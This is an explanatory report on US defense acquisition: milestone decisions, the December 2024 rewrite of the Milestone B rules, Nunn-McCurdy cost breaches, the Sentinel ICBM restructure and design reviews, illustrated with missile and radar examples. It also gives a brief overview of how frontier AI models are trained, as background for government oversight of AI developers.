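# Staged design reviews in US defense acquisition and their use for oversight of frontier AI training

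## How the US military develops weapons through contractors

The US Department of Defense (DoD) pays private companies to design and build most of its weapons, and it commits the money years before there is an aircraft, missile or submarine to inspect. Government engineers follow the work by reviewing the design at set stages, and at a few milestones a senior official decides whether the program may enter its next phase. Governments have a similar problem overseeing the companies that train the most capable AI models, because a model gains most of its abilities before anyone outside the company sees it.

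DoD expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapons, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The assessment covers 104 programs, including 75 major defense acquisition programs, which are subject to statutory rules on milestones and cost reporting. A program generally belongs to this class if DoD expects to spend more than $525 million on research and development or more than $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). GAO found that these programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability.

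The Department of Defense (DoD) adopted "Department of War" as a secondary title in 2025 after a presidential executive order, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Issues New IT Category Management Policy* (2026). This report uses "DoD" for both names.

An older overview, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, divides the path to a new weapon into three steps: the military identifies a need, DoD sets a budget, and DoD acquires the system. Two organizations do most of the work in the third step. The program office is the government team that manages the development and purchase of one weapon system. The prime contractor is the company that holds the main development contract and is responsible for its subcontractors. A program office usually has no direct contract with a subcontractor, such as the firm that makes a missile's guidance unit, so it gets much of its information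 about that firm from the prime contractor.

### Buying something that does not exist yet

A truck buyer can drive a truck and compare it with a rival's before deciding whether to buy, but a program office starting a new fighter has only requirements and proposals to judge. For the first several years it buys engineering labor, which it inspects by reviewing drawings, analyses and test results. A complete prototype comes late, when the contractor has finished the detailed design and may have ordered parts for production. Fixing a flaw that would earlier have taken a few weeks of redrawing can then mean rebuilding hardware.

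The contractor also knows more than the government does. Its engineers see which tests failed, which supplier is late and how much spare weight the design has left. Government officials learn these things if the contract requires the company to report them, if officials are present, or if someone volunteers them. The company has some reason not to volunteer bad news, which can lose it the next contract. The program office isn't neutral either, because its own program is at stake. GAO found this year that some of the costliest programs had delayed interim events without changing their planned delivery dates, so an official who followed only those dates would have missed the delays. The auditors doubted the dates and expect the 12-year average to rise.

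The type of contract determines who pays when a weapon costs more than expected. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs, whatever they turn out to be, plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the company delivers for an agreed price and absorbs any overrun. Suppose, for example, that the parties estimate a development job will cost $1 billion and agree on a fee of $80 million, but the job ends up costing $1.4 billion. The government would pay $1.48 billion under a cost-reimbursement contract, assuming all the costs are allowable and the fee stays fixed. Under a fixed-price contract for $1.08 billion, it would pay only that amount, and the company would lose $320 million.

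- With reimbursement and a fixed fee, the government pays $1.48 billion and the company still earns its $80 million.
- With a firm fixed price of $1.08 billion, the company loses $320 million.
- With reimbursement and an incentive fee under which the company bears 20 percent of any overrun, the company gives up its whole $80 million fee and the government bears the other $320 million.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the company need not work past the estimated cost, and the government need not pay beyond it, until a government contracting officer adds money. But if the officer adds none, the government is left with a half-finished design that no other company can easily take over.

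Fixed prices work well for mature products, but nobody can estimate the cost of a new system well. A careful company adds a large premium for the risk, while a less careful one bids low. If the low bidder's losses mount, the government may end up with a supplier that cuts corners or asks to renegotiate the contract for a weapon the military still needs. So DoD tends to reimburse contractors' costs where the technical uncertainty is greatest and use fixed prices closer to production, though not strictly. For example, GAO's entry for one program with Austal USA as prime contractor lists two kinds of fixed-price terms covering detail design as well as construction.

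The government most needs to see into a contractor's work during development, when it is reimbursing the contractor's costs and therefore paying for mistakes as they happen.

### The phases and the milestones between them

DoD Instruction 5000.85 sets out the standard sequence for large systems, which includes Milestones A, B and C. This sequence is one of six routes, which DoD calls pathways. The others include a faster one for prototypes and one for software. The Department of the Air Force's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2022) reprints the instruction word for word and marks the service's own additions.

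Before Milestone A, the military service compares possible solutions, usually with the help of small study contracts, and its acquisition executive picks a program manager and sets up the program office. Milestone A then starts the technology maturation and risk reduction phase, in which several companies normally compete, building prototypes of the uncertain parts and demonstrating them in realistic conditions. The aim is to reduce the risk enough that the government can sign a development contract with confidence. The preliminary design review (PDR) checks whether the overall design can meet the requirement at acceptable risk. It takes place before the phase ends unless the milestone official grants a waiver.

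Milestone B admits the program to engineering and manufacturing development, the costly phase in which the contractor completes the full design. The decision must meet a statutory test, and the instruction requires the program to show that it has adequately reduced all sources of risk, from immature technology to manufacturing and cost. The official who approves entry also approves the program's baseline for cost, schedule and performance, and writes down in advance the criteria for starting production. Some time before Milestone B, the same official approves the request for proposals for the development contract, and the instruction allows that approval to satisfy requirements of the Milestone B decision. Much of the decision may already be settled once companies have bid on a fixed set of requirements.

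During development the contractor finishes the detailed hardware and software designs. The critical design review (CDR), held before the contractor starts making prototypes, assesses whether the design is stable enough to build and test. A military test organization separate from the program office does some of the testing that follows. Milestone C begins production and deployment, at first at a low rate. For major programs, the Pentagon's director of operational testing then reports whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable, and the program may go beyond the low rate only after that report.

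Ships and spacecraft often do not follow the usual sequence. Each one costs too much to build only for testing, so the first one built undergoes the tests and then goes into service. For such programs, the instruction lets officials combine Milestones B and C and add decision points later.

Evidence is mixed on where in this sequence most cost growth occurs. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts place most historical cost growth in engineering development. But in program reports for 2012 to 2021, more than half of the breaches of the legal thresholds for cost growth occurred after Milestone C. Some of those breaches happened because DoD bought fewer units than planned, which raised the cost of each. A breach in production can also result from a design that the contractor settled years earlier, so the two findings are compatible.

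DoD is now changing who runs this sequence. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 a reorganization of the offices above the program managers, under portfolio acquisition executives who are each responsible for a group of related programs. The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from the same month, promises these executives authority to move money and adjust system features. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice on acquisition procedure, reports that an Air Force memorandum delegates milestone decisions to them, except for certain programs, including the largest ones that the Pentagon reviews centrally. It is unclear how much power the executives will have in practice. GAO's *Weapon Systems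 Acquisition*, a review of the services' reform plans, found some hesitancy within the services about letting portfolio managers make trade-offs freely.

The milestones have stayed in place so far. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no change to Instruction 5000.85 after November 2021, although DoD revised the umbrella instruction for all six pathways in April 2026.

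### How ready is a technology?

Program offices and auditors use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9, as a common measure of how far a technology has developed. A shortened version of the scale in GAO's assessment follows.

| Level | What the developers can show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic scientific principles, in paper studies |
| 2 | A possible application, still speculative |
| 3 | Laboratory proof of concept for separate elements |
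| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components with realistic supporting parts, in a simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype in a relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory |
| 7 | A prototype close to the planned system in real operating conditions, such as on an aircraft or in space |
| 8 | The actual system in final form, qualified by test |
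| 9 | The actual system, proven on missions |

A technology moves up the readiness scale when someone has tested a version closer to the final product in conditions closer to real use. The steps to levels 6 and 7 are large. Each level describes a single technology, so a radar and an engine may both be at level 7 and still cause trouble when engineers fit them into the same aircraft.

GAO recommends that programs start development only with mature technologies, but its figures suggest that DoD often starts without them. On the faster pathway, which DoD intends for prototypes and fielding within five years, 18 of 40 programs between 2018 and 2025 entered with immature technologies. Nine programs that entered with several immature technologies made only limited progress in maturing them. GAO recommended that DoD's policies require programs on this pathway either to start with mature technologies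 or to develop the immature ones separately, and DoD agreed.

### Insight and oversight

DoD assigns insight and oversight to different people, though people often use "oversight" for both. Insight is the ability to see what a developer is doing and what it has found, while oversight is the authority to direct, approve or stop the work.

The milestone decision is a clear case of oversight. Under Instruction 5000.85, the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may enter its next phase, is the "sole and final decision authority". Boards and staff groups prepare the decision and advise the official, and the instruction states that the senior staff teams are not decision bodies. If the official withholds approval at Milestone B, the program does not enter engineering development.

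According to DAU's *Technical Reviews and Risk Assessments*, a reference page for program staff, the Pentagon's research and engineering office takes part in the design reviews of the largest programs and writes its own assessments of the preliminary and critical reviews. The assessments cover technical risk, the state of the design and the program's readiness to proceed. The office sends them to the official who makes the milestone decision, but it cannot halt a program on its own authority.

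Decision authority and technical assessment are each weak alone. An official who can stop a program but has no information beyond the program's own briefings will mostly approve what it proposes. Engineers who see everything but cannot stop the program can only hope that someone acts on their report. DoD combines the two by scheduling the technical assessment to reach the official before the decision.

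### How a frontier AI model is made

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its developer begins with pre-training, in which a very large neural network learns to predict the next piece of text (and often of images or other data) across an enormous collection of material. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. A run can occupy many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Engineers can forecast fairly well from smaller runs how the prediction error will fall, but they can infer much less from it about which skills the model will have at the end. The resulting model has broad knowledge and general ability but does not yet behave as a dependable assistant.

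Post-training shapes that behavior and adds skills. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of its responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves, happens during and after these stages. Internal deployment often comes next, with staff using the model for their own coding and research, sometimes well before the public has access. The developer then releases the model through an app, through a paid interface for other companies' software, or by publishing its parameters. The order is loose, because developers use unfinished models inside the company while post-training continues and build several successive products on one pre-trained base. Normally the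 company pays for all this itself, and no government program office has ordered the model.

Engineers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, throughout training so that they can restart after a hardware failure or compare versions. Software usually saves them on a schedule, without any decision about whether training should continue. A review point is a planned moment when people examine development before it continues. Evaluators at a review point may well test a saved checkpoint, but a developer can save thousands of checkpoints in a run that has no review point.

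## Milestone decisions and what can reopen them

Milestone B commits DoD to the most expensive phase of development, and section 4252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out what the milestone decision authority must do before approving it. Congress enacted the provision in January 2006 and has amended it more than a dozen times. The two latest amendments, in December 2024 and December 2025, reduced what the official has to vouch for. DoD can rescind an approval years later if the program changes or its costs grow, as happened with Sentinel, the Air Force's new land-based nuclear missile.

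### Taking a program through Milestone B

Suppose the Air Force wants 400 cruise missiles of a new type. Companies have built prototypes of the difficult parts, the overall design has passed its preliminary design review (PDR), and the program office is asking to enter engineering and manufacturing development.

The official must first ensure three things. The information about the program must be sufficient to justify entering the phase. The trade-offs among cost, schedule, technical feasibility and performance must leave the missile affordable, both per unit and over its whole life, and the Secretary of the Air Force and the service's chief of staff must concur in them. (If the last 100 miles of range require an engine that adds $3 million to every missile, for instance, the service may give up those miles.) Finally, there must be sound plans for moving into production. The statute does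 not define "sufficient" or "sound", so the official has a good deal of discretion.

The official must also confirm having considered a list of factors, which currently has 14 entries.

| Subject | Factors the official must confirm having considered |
|---|---|
| Design and technology | A PDR and a formal assessment after it; demonstration of the technology in a relevant environment |
| Cost and money | Affordability compared with alternative systems; reasonable life-cycle cost and schedule estimates; an estimated unit cost and a date for first usable capability; expected funding |
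| Alternatives | Market research, including commercial products; an analysis of alternatives, or early experiments with a combatant commander |
| Support after delivery | Likely drivers of operating cost and readiness; needs for government repair depots; plans to acquire technical data; an approved sustainment plan |
| Other rules | Compliance with DoD policy; for ships, a separate statutory requirement |

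The phrase "relevant environment" matches level 6 on the readiness scale, so our missile's engine should have run in something like a high-fidelity test facility.

The cost estimates need the concurrence of the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), who heads a Pentagon office of analysts outside the military services. A separate section of Title 10 provides for an independent cost estimate, so the official should have figures from outside the program's own staff. The program office knows the design best, but a high estimate could get the program canceled. Independent analysts can look at what similar weapons ended up costing. If the program office estimates $20 million per missile and the independent analysts estimate $24 million, the difference over 400 missiles is $1.6 billion, which somebody has to explain before the service budgets for the lower number.

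An independent technical risk assessment similarly examines the engineering, identifying technologies or manufacturing processes that nobody has yet demonstrated in realistic conditions. Its findings directly affect the cost estimate, since redesign tends to happen in immature parts.

An official who approves signs a written record confirming that the decision took the listed factors into account, and must keep records of the basis for the decision. Within 15 days the official must send the signed record to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. Any of these committees can then ask for an explanation or the underlying documents. The answer must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. Congress learns of the decision after the fact, and nothing in the section lets a committee block an approval, although Congress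 still controls the program's budget.

### What the official used to certify

Before December 2024, the law required more of the official. Under the older text, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), the official had to assess the program formally after the PDR and certify that it "demonstrates a high likelihood of accomplishing its intended mission". The official also had to certify, based on an independent review and technical risk assessment, that the technology had worked in a relevant environment. The text also required written findings, for example that the program was affordable and that its cost estimates were reasonable.

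The December 2024 amendment replaced the certifications, changing the section's heading from "certification required before" Milestone B approval to "factors to be considered before" it. The amendment also removed the references to a high likelihood of success and to the independent technical risk assessment. DoD's research and engineering office still writes these assessments for the largest programs.

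Suppose our missile's engine has run only on a laboratory bench. Under the older text, the official could not honestly certify the technology and would have had to wait or issue a waiver. A waiver was lawful only if DoD would otherwise have been unable to meet critical national security objectives. An official who issued one had to send Congress the reasons within 30 days. Until the program met the requirement, the official had to review it at least once a year, and every budget document for the program had to state prominently that the requirement was unmet.

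On a plain reading of the current text, the official can consider the state of the engine, judge the risk acceptable, record having considered it and approve the program. The official only has to confirm that the factors "were considered". A lawyer could object that the factors are worded as statements of fact ("The technology ... has been demonstrated"), and that nobody can properly confirm a fact that is untrue. However, Congress deleted the waiver procedure in the same amendment, presumably because an official who need not certify anything has nothing to waive. Congress also no longer receives a separate warning when a program is approved despite an unproven technology.

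Congress also receives less by default. The older law required a summary report within 15 days that included the service's cost estimate, the independent estimate, and a list of critical technologies not yet demonstrated. The committees now receive the signed record and have to ask for the rest. The law also no longer bars the official from delegating the certification or the waiver.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Nobody can know at Milestone B that a weapon will work, and "high likelihood" was never given a number, so the certification may have encouraged officials to sign something they could not back. Recording the risks and openly accepting them may be more honest. It is also hard to argue that certification kept weak programs out, because Sentinel was approved in 2020, when certification was required. The amendment's larger drawback seems to me to be the loss of the automatic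 warnings, from which outsiders could see which approvals rested on unfinished work.

Congress shortened the list again a year later. The printed official code, which runs through the 2024 amendment, has 15 factors. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, an unofficial copy updated in April 2026, has 14. According to its notes, Public Law 119-60, the defense authorization act of December 2025, removed the factor concerning the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews what the services ask for. Until then, the official had to confirm having considered whether the council had done its work on the program, including analyzing the operational requirements.

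### What can reopen a decision

After a milestone approval, section 4252 requires the program manager to immediately notify the milestone decision authority of any change that alters the substantive basis for the decision or makes the program deviate significantly from the material the authority saw. The authority may then rescind the approval if it determines that the approval is no longer valid.

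If the engine of the example missile fails its tests and needs a different fuel, the program manager should report it that day, without waiting for the next scheduled review. The weakness is that the duty falls on the person with the most to lose from reporting, who also has to judge what counts as significant. The official who receives the report approved the program and may choose to do nothing.

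The Nunn-McCurdy Act leaves less to judgment. Congress passed it in the early 1980s and named it after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy, and it now sits in sections 4371 to 4377 of Title 10. It sets percentage limits on the growth of a program's cost per unit. There are two measures of unit cost:

$$\text{Program acquisition unit cost} = \frac{\text{development} + \text{procurement} + \text{program-specific construction}}{\text{total units, including usable development units}}$$

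$$\text{Average procurement unit cost} = \frac{\text{procurement}}{\text{units bought with procurement money}}$$

The first measure divides the program's total cost by the number of units it produces, while the second leaves out development costs. Both use constant dollars, so general inflation does not count as cost growth. The program compares each measure with two baselines, the original one from the start of development and the current one, which may have been revised. Without the original baseline, a program could keep revising its baseline upward and grow indefinitely in small steps.

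| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15 percent | At least 30 percent |
| Critical | At least 25 percent | At least 50 percent |

These are the long-standing thresholds. Congress rewrote much of acquisition law in December 2025, so anyone relying on the exact percentages should check them against the current code.

Suppose the 400 missiles entered development with a plan to spend $2 billion on development, $5.6 billion on procurement and $400 million on construction. The total is $8 billion, or $20 million per missile, and the procurement cost alone is $14 million per missile. Three years later the estimates have risen to $3.2 billion, $6.4 billion and $800 million. The total is now $10.4 billion, or $26 million per missile, which is 30 percent above the baseline and a critical breach. That is enough to trigger the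 law, even though procurement cost per missile has risen only about 14 percent, to $16 million, which is below even the lower threshold.

The formula can also produce a breach when nothing has gone wrong in the factory. If the Air Force keeps the original estimates but cuts its order from 400 missiles to 200, procurement falls to $2.8 billion and the whole program to $5.2 billion. But the cost per missile is again $26 million, because the same development and construction costs are spread over half as many missiles.

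After a significant breach the service has to notify Congress. After a critical one, the law presumes that DoD will terminate the program. To keep it, the Secretary of Defense must certify to Congress that:

- the program is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost;
- CAPE has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
- the program has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it;
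- the management structure is adequate to control further growth.

Even after certification, DoD has to restructure the program to address the causes of the growth, rescind its most recent milestone approval, and obtain a new one before taking on most new contract work. There is an exception for growth that comes mainly from a change in quantity, such as the halved order above. Otherwise, rescission is mandatory, whereas under section 4252 it is optional.

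### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the land-based nuclear missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since the 1970s. Northrop Grumman is the prime contractor. Besides the missile, the program includes 450 silos, 24 launch centers, three command posts and about 8,000 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, according to Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*, a Russian wire story from December 2026 that draws on Northrop's statements.

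DoD approved the Sentinel ICBM program's entry into engineering and manufacturing development in 2020. The Air Force planned to convert the existing Minuteman silos, and a formal environmental decision adopted that approach in May 2023. This plan would have reused 80 percent of the existing utility corridors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*, which summarizes an October 2026 government notice.

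In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the program had incurred a critical breach, with unit cost at least 37 percent above the baseline. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief at the time, completed the required review that July and certified that the program should continue. DoD then put the cost of a modified program at about $141 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate. DoD attributed most of the growth to the launch facilities, the launch centers and the work of converting them, and a smaller part to the missile. LaPlante rescinded the Milestone B approval and ordered a restructure.

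The restructure has almost entirely changed the plan for the ground works. The October 2026 notice describes key milestones as "no longer achievable" because of the cost and schedule risks of converting old silos, and the Air Force now intends to build new ones. Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month* reports that Sentinel is larger than the missile it replaces. Hadley (2026) reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the service may have to buy land for 120 of the new silos.

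In September 2026, Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapon systems, told reporters that one of the first steps in restructuring Sentinel was to bring together the four-star officers who own the requirements. Their hard conversation started with the size of the launch control complexes, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*. White said the program had since settled most of that design. But the size of a launch center is a basic fact about a construction project, and officials were still working it out after the 2020 approval. That decision seems to have approved the whole system for full development when only the missile was reasonably well understood.

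Losing its milestone approval did not stop the program. Over four months in 2026, crews moved the parts of an inert missile across the country and stacked them on a test pad in California. The missile also completed a critical design review, which normally comes after Milestone B, and Northrop Grumman said the review had confirmed that the design was mature enough for flight tests. The company said in December that the Air Force had approved flight tests to start in 2027. In effect, rescission is an order to justify the program again while much of the engineering continues. Continuing the work was probably sensible for a missile that was largely sound, since stopping would have dispersed the engineers and added to the cost.

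The new Milestone B decision was still pending when the latest reports appeared. In February the Air Force expected it by the end of 2026, with the first missiles in service in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). White said in September that the program was on track for the decision, and Defense Daily gave December as a possible date. But when reporters asked about cost, he answered, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now," according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). He was comfortable with what he had seen and expected the figure to be in the range officials had discussed all along. CAPE and the Air Force's cost agency are working on the data with the program.

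That leaves a tight schedule. The official has to consider cost estimates that CAPE has concurred with, and three months before the possible date there was no estimate. The draft environmental review of the new silo sites is due in fall 2027 and the final version in spring 2028. If DoD keeps to its plan, it will approve Sentinel for the second time while the ground works, which caused the first failure, are again the least settled part of the program. According to Defense Daily's summary of the July assessment, GAO also sees considerable uncertainty in the program, citing the maturing design, the work of building infrastructure across several states, and shortages of suppliers and workers.

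### Moving decisions to portfolio executives

Sentinel is already part of the new management structure that DoD began to build in November 2025. Maj. Gen. William Rogers is the Air Force's portfolio acquisition executive for intercontinental ballistic missiles, and White manages a portfolio of the most critical programs above the services' usual chain. White also shares direct authority over an Army Corps of Engineers task force that runs the construction, and he says this arrangement has kept the ground works from holding back the rest of the program.

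The reform began with an April 2025 executive order that directed DoD to plan for faster and more flexible buying. On November 7, 2025, Hegseth signed two memoranda, one on acquisition and one on the process for setting joint requirements. The first renamed the acquisition system the Warfighting Acquisition System and directed officials to cut steps that add no value and to move accountable decisions closer to the people who carry them out, according to SC Media. The Department of the Air Force has since set up seven portfolio offices and the Army six, according to DefenseScoop.

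So the legal test for Milestone B stays nearly the same, but a different person may apply it. Section 4252 defines the milestone decision authority as whichever official DoD designates and no longer forbids delegation, so DoD can assign the role to a portfolio executive without new legislation. However, DoD budgets by program, and portfolio executives cannot move funds freely among their programs unless Congress approves a different budget structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*.

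Reformers argue that layers of approval cause delay. A program that wants to drop a troublesome requirement may need agreement from separate officials in charge of requirements, budgets and acquisition, each with their own calendar and paperwork. If six offices review the package in turn and each takes 30 days, approval takes about six months, and a single objection can restart the process. Offices are seldom held responsible for the delay their objections cause, but they may be held responsible for letting a bad program through. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that incentives inside the Pentagon favor continuity over experiment and feed a risk-averse culture that limits rapid innovation.

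GAO's reports support much of the reformers' diagnosis. *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) finds that DoD's costliest weapon programs have wasted billions of dollars since 1990, often without delivering anything usable. GAO's December 3, 2026 assessment adds that the traditional requirements and portfolio policies made it hard to use feedback from troops and to share data, and contributed to billions in spending on capabilities that did not consistently meet the need or arrive in time.

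GAO's assessment compared each service's reform plans with the practices leading companies use to develop products quickly. The plans provided for stakeholders to advise portfolio managers, but they fell short on iterative development, in which a team releases a basic version early and improves it in cycles. They also fell short on trade-off authority, which the services hesitated to hand over. GAO attributed the shortfalls partly to the difficulty of joining requirements, budgets and acquisition, which have long run as separate processes. It recommended adjustments while the services finish writing their policies. Across the department, the reforms shift attention from oversight of individual systems to big-picture issues.

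One argument against removing approvals is that problems can be missed when fewer people check. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a July 2026 GAO report, which found that after staff reductions, weapons reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. That finding concerns testing, but officials who approve milestones depend on the same kind of independent evidence. Program offices are also short of staff. For GAO's annual assessment, most programs reported workforce problems, and most were not filling the jobs of people who had left. A portfolio executive who decides quickly with little evidence may decide badly.

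Portfolio executives also have a conflict of interest, because DoD expects them to deliver weapons fast and they decide at milestones whether one of those weapons should wait. A more senior official has less at stake in any one program but also knows less about it. The Air Force memorandum mentioned earlier keeps some protection against this conflict by leaving the largest programs to central review.

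Sentinel supports neither side as much as it might seem to. The older, layered system approved the program in 2020, with a certification requirement in force, so extra signatures did not guarantee a sound plan. But it isn't clear that a shorter chain of approval would have caught the problem either. DoD had to reopen the decision because cost growth passed a percentage limit that Congress had set decades earlier, and a portfolio executive with a schedule to meet would have no power to waive that limit.

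Nobody has yet measured whether the new arrangement is faster. Congress has called for a comparison of the old and reformed processes that covers their steps, decision points, responsible organizations, the time each step takes and the effectiveness of each process.

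## Preliminary and critical design reviews

The official who makes a milestone decision, either a portfolio executive or someone more senior, relies on engineers to explain the design. The engineers base much of their account on technical reviews, where the contractor presents its work and government specialists question it. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), better known as DoD Instruction 5000.88, lists six system-level reviews. The program manager must hold each one, or an equivalent, unless the officials who approve the program's systems engineering plan agree to waive it. That plan describes how the program will run its engineering, including when each review will happen and the criteria for starting and finishing it.

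| Review | What the reviewers want to establish | Effect on the technical baseline |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements review or system functional review | The developer understands the requirements and has defined what the system must do | The functional review sets the functional baseline |
| Preliminary design review (PDR) | The overall design can meet the requirement at acceptable risk | Sets the allocated baseline |
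| Critical design review (CDR) | The detailed design is stable enough to build and test | Sets the initial product baseline |
| System verification review or functional configuration audit | The system performs as specified | Checks performance against the earlier baselines |
| Production readiness review | The design and the production plans are ready | None |
| Physical configuration audit | A unit as built matches its documents | Sets the final product baseline |

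DoD has not amended the instruction since November 2020, and the Department of War's *DoW Instructions* still listed it in September 2026.

### Baselines and an example radar

A technical baseline is an agreed, recorded description of the system, which people can change only through a controlled procedure. A program builds up three of them. Suppose the Air Force wants a radar for a surveillance aircraft. The radar must detect a fighter at 300 km, weigh at most 600 kg and draw at most 30 kW from the aircraft's generators.

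The functional baseline records those requirements and how the program will verify them. The allocated baseline divides them among the parts. For example, the antenna might be allowed 250 kg and the cooling unit 130 kg. Each part has its own specification and a document describing how it connects to the other parts and to the aircraft. The product baseline describes the parts in enough detail for a factory to make them.

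Control matters because every team on the radar has good reasons to want a few more kilograms. If three teams each add 20 kg, they use a tenth of the weight limit, and nobody may notice until someone weighs the finished radar. Once the allocated baseline is in force, the antenna team has to ask for more weight, and engineers whose parts would be affected can object. Under Instruction 5000.88 the program also keeps a log of changes and an audit trail of design decisions, so people can find out years later who agreed to the heavier antenna and why.

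According to DAU's *Design System*, the government's program manager takes control of the functional baseline at the system functional review. When the system-level CDR is complete, the authority to approve major changes to the product baseline also passes from the contractor to the program manager. Before then, the contractor can usually replace a processor without the government's approval, as long as the design still meets higher-level specifications.

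### The preliminary design review

The system-level PDR follows a series of smaller ones. For the radar, the antenna, signal processor, cooling unit and power supply would each have a PDR, and the system review would then check that the four designs work together.

The program writes its PDR criteria into the systems engineering plan by Milestone A, before most of the design work starts. DAU's *Preliminary Design Review (PDR)* lists nearly 50 standard criteria, which the chief engineer adapts to the program. The system review should not begin until the program has met its criteria and closed the action items from earlier reviews. One standard criterion is out of date because it calls for formal validation of the user's requirements under a process that DoD replaced in January 2026, according to DAU's log of policy changes.

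Reviewers need the documents in advance, and the contract says which ones the contractor must deliver and when. For a PDR they include:

- the specifications for each hardware and software element, and the documents describing the interfaces between them;
- analyses of predicted performance, reliability and the ways the system could fail;
- risk assessments, with a plan for reducing each serious risk;
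- an updated cost model, and a schedule that runs through to the CDR;
- the software architecture, software requirements and development plan.

The contractor's engineers present the design, and engineers from its main subcontractors should be there to answer for their own parts. The government's program manager, lead systems engineer and developmental testers take part, along with people from the force that will use the radar. In the largest programs, the program manager must invite the Pentagon's research and engineering office to both the system and subsystem reviews.

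Practice differs on who chairs these reviews. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Audits* leaves the choice to the military service, which may pick the program manager, the systems engineer or another expert. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipment and Computer Software* (2009), a standard for Air Force space contracts, made the contractor's program manager the chair and the government's contracting officer or a delegate the co-chair. The contractor ran the meeting and published the minutes, while the government co-chair approved the agenda, chose the review team and decided whether the contractor could proceed. That split seems reasonable, since the contractor knows the design best and has to organize the evidence. But a government chair from the program office, like the contractor, has an interest in a good result, so the choice of chair does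 little to make a review independent.

Instruction 5000.88 requires a separate team to provide independent review. The service's acquisition executive approves the team's members, who must have no organizational or personal ties to the program office. They send their findings directly to the executive, and the program manager must correct any problems they find to the executive's satisfaction.

In the meeting, the reviewers trace each requirement down to the parts that will meet it, then ask what evidence supports the prediction. Much of this concerns margin, the unused part of a limit:

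$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{limit} - \text{current estimate}}{\text{limit}}$$

Weight and power estimates tend to rise as engineers add brackets, shielding and connectors that the early analyses left out. Suppose the radar's plan therefore requires margins of at least 15 percent for weight and 10 percent for power at the PDR, falling to 5 percent for both at the CDR. The table gives the estimates at the two reviews.

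| Part | Weight ceiling set at PDR (kg) | Weight at PDR (kg) | Weight at CDR (kg) | Power at PDR (kW) | Power at CDR (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | 250 | 220 | 236 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Signal processor | 100 | 90 | 94 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Cooling unit | 130 | 110 | 128 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Power supply and cabling | 90 | 80 | 97 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Reserve | 30 | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 600 | 500 | 555 | 27.0 | 28.2 |
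| Margin | – | 16.7% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

At the PDR the radar meets both thresholds, with nothing to spare on power. Suppose that a prototype antenna, tested the month before, had needed 18 kW instead of 16 to reach the required range, and that the extra heat had added 0.5 kW to the cooling load. The new total of 29.5 kW is still within the limit, but the radar fails its PDR because the margin has fallen to 1.7 percent. If power grows as it does in the table, the finished radar will overload the generators.

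The program could look for a more efficient antenna, ask for more power from the aircraft, or ask the Air Force to accept a shorter range. The last option may be cheaper than it sounds. A radar signal weakens on the way out and the echo weakens again on the way back, so if nothing else changes, range grows only with the fourth root of transmitted power:

$$300 \text{ km} \times \left(\frac{16}{18}\right)^{1/4} \approx 291 \text{ km}$$

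Reducing the range by about 9 km would bring the antenna back to 16 kW and restore the margin. The engineers can't make that trade themselves, because they don't set the range requirement. The preliminary design review is a good time to ask the people who do, since nobody has built anything expensive yet.

The radar could also fail the review even with plenty of margin. If its transmitter modules had run only on a laboratory bench, the program wouldn't have demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment. If the program and the aircraft's manufacturer hadn't agreed on the temperature of the air reaching the cooling unit, the 110 kg estimate would be a guess.

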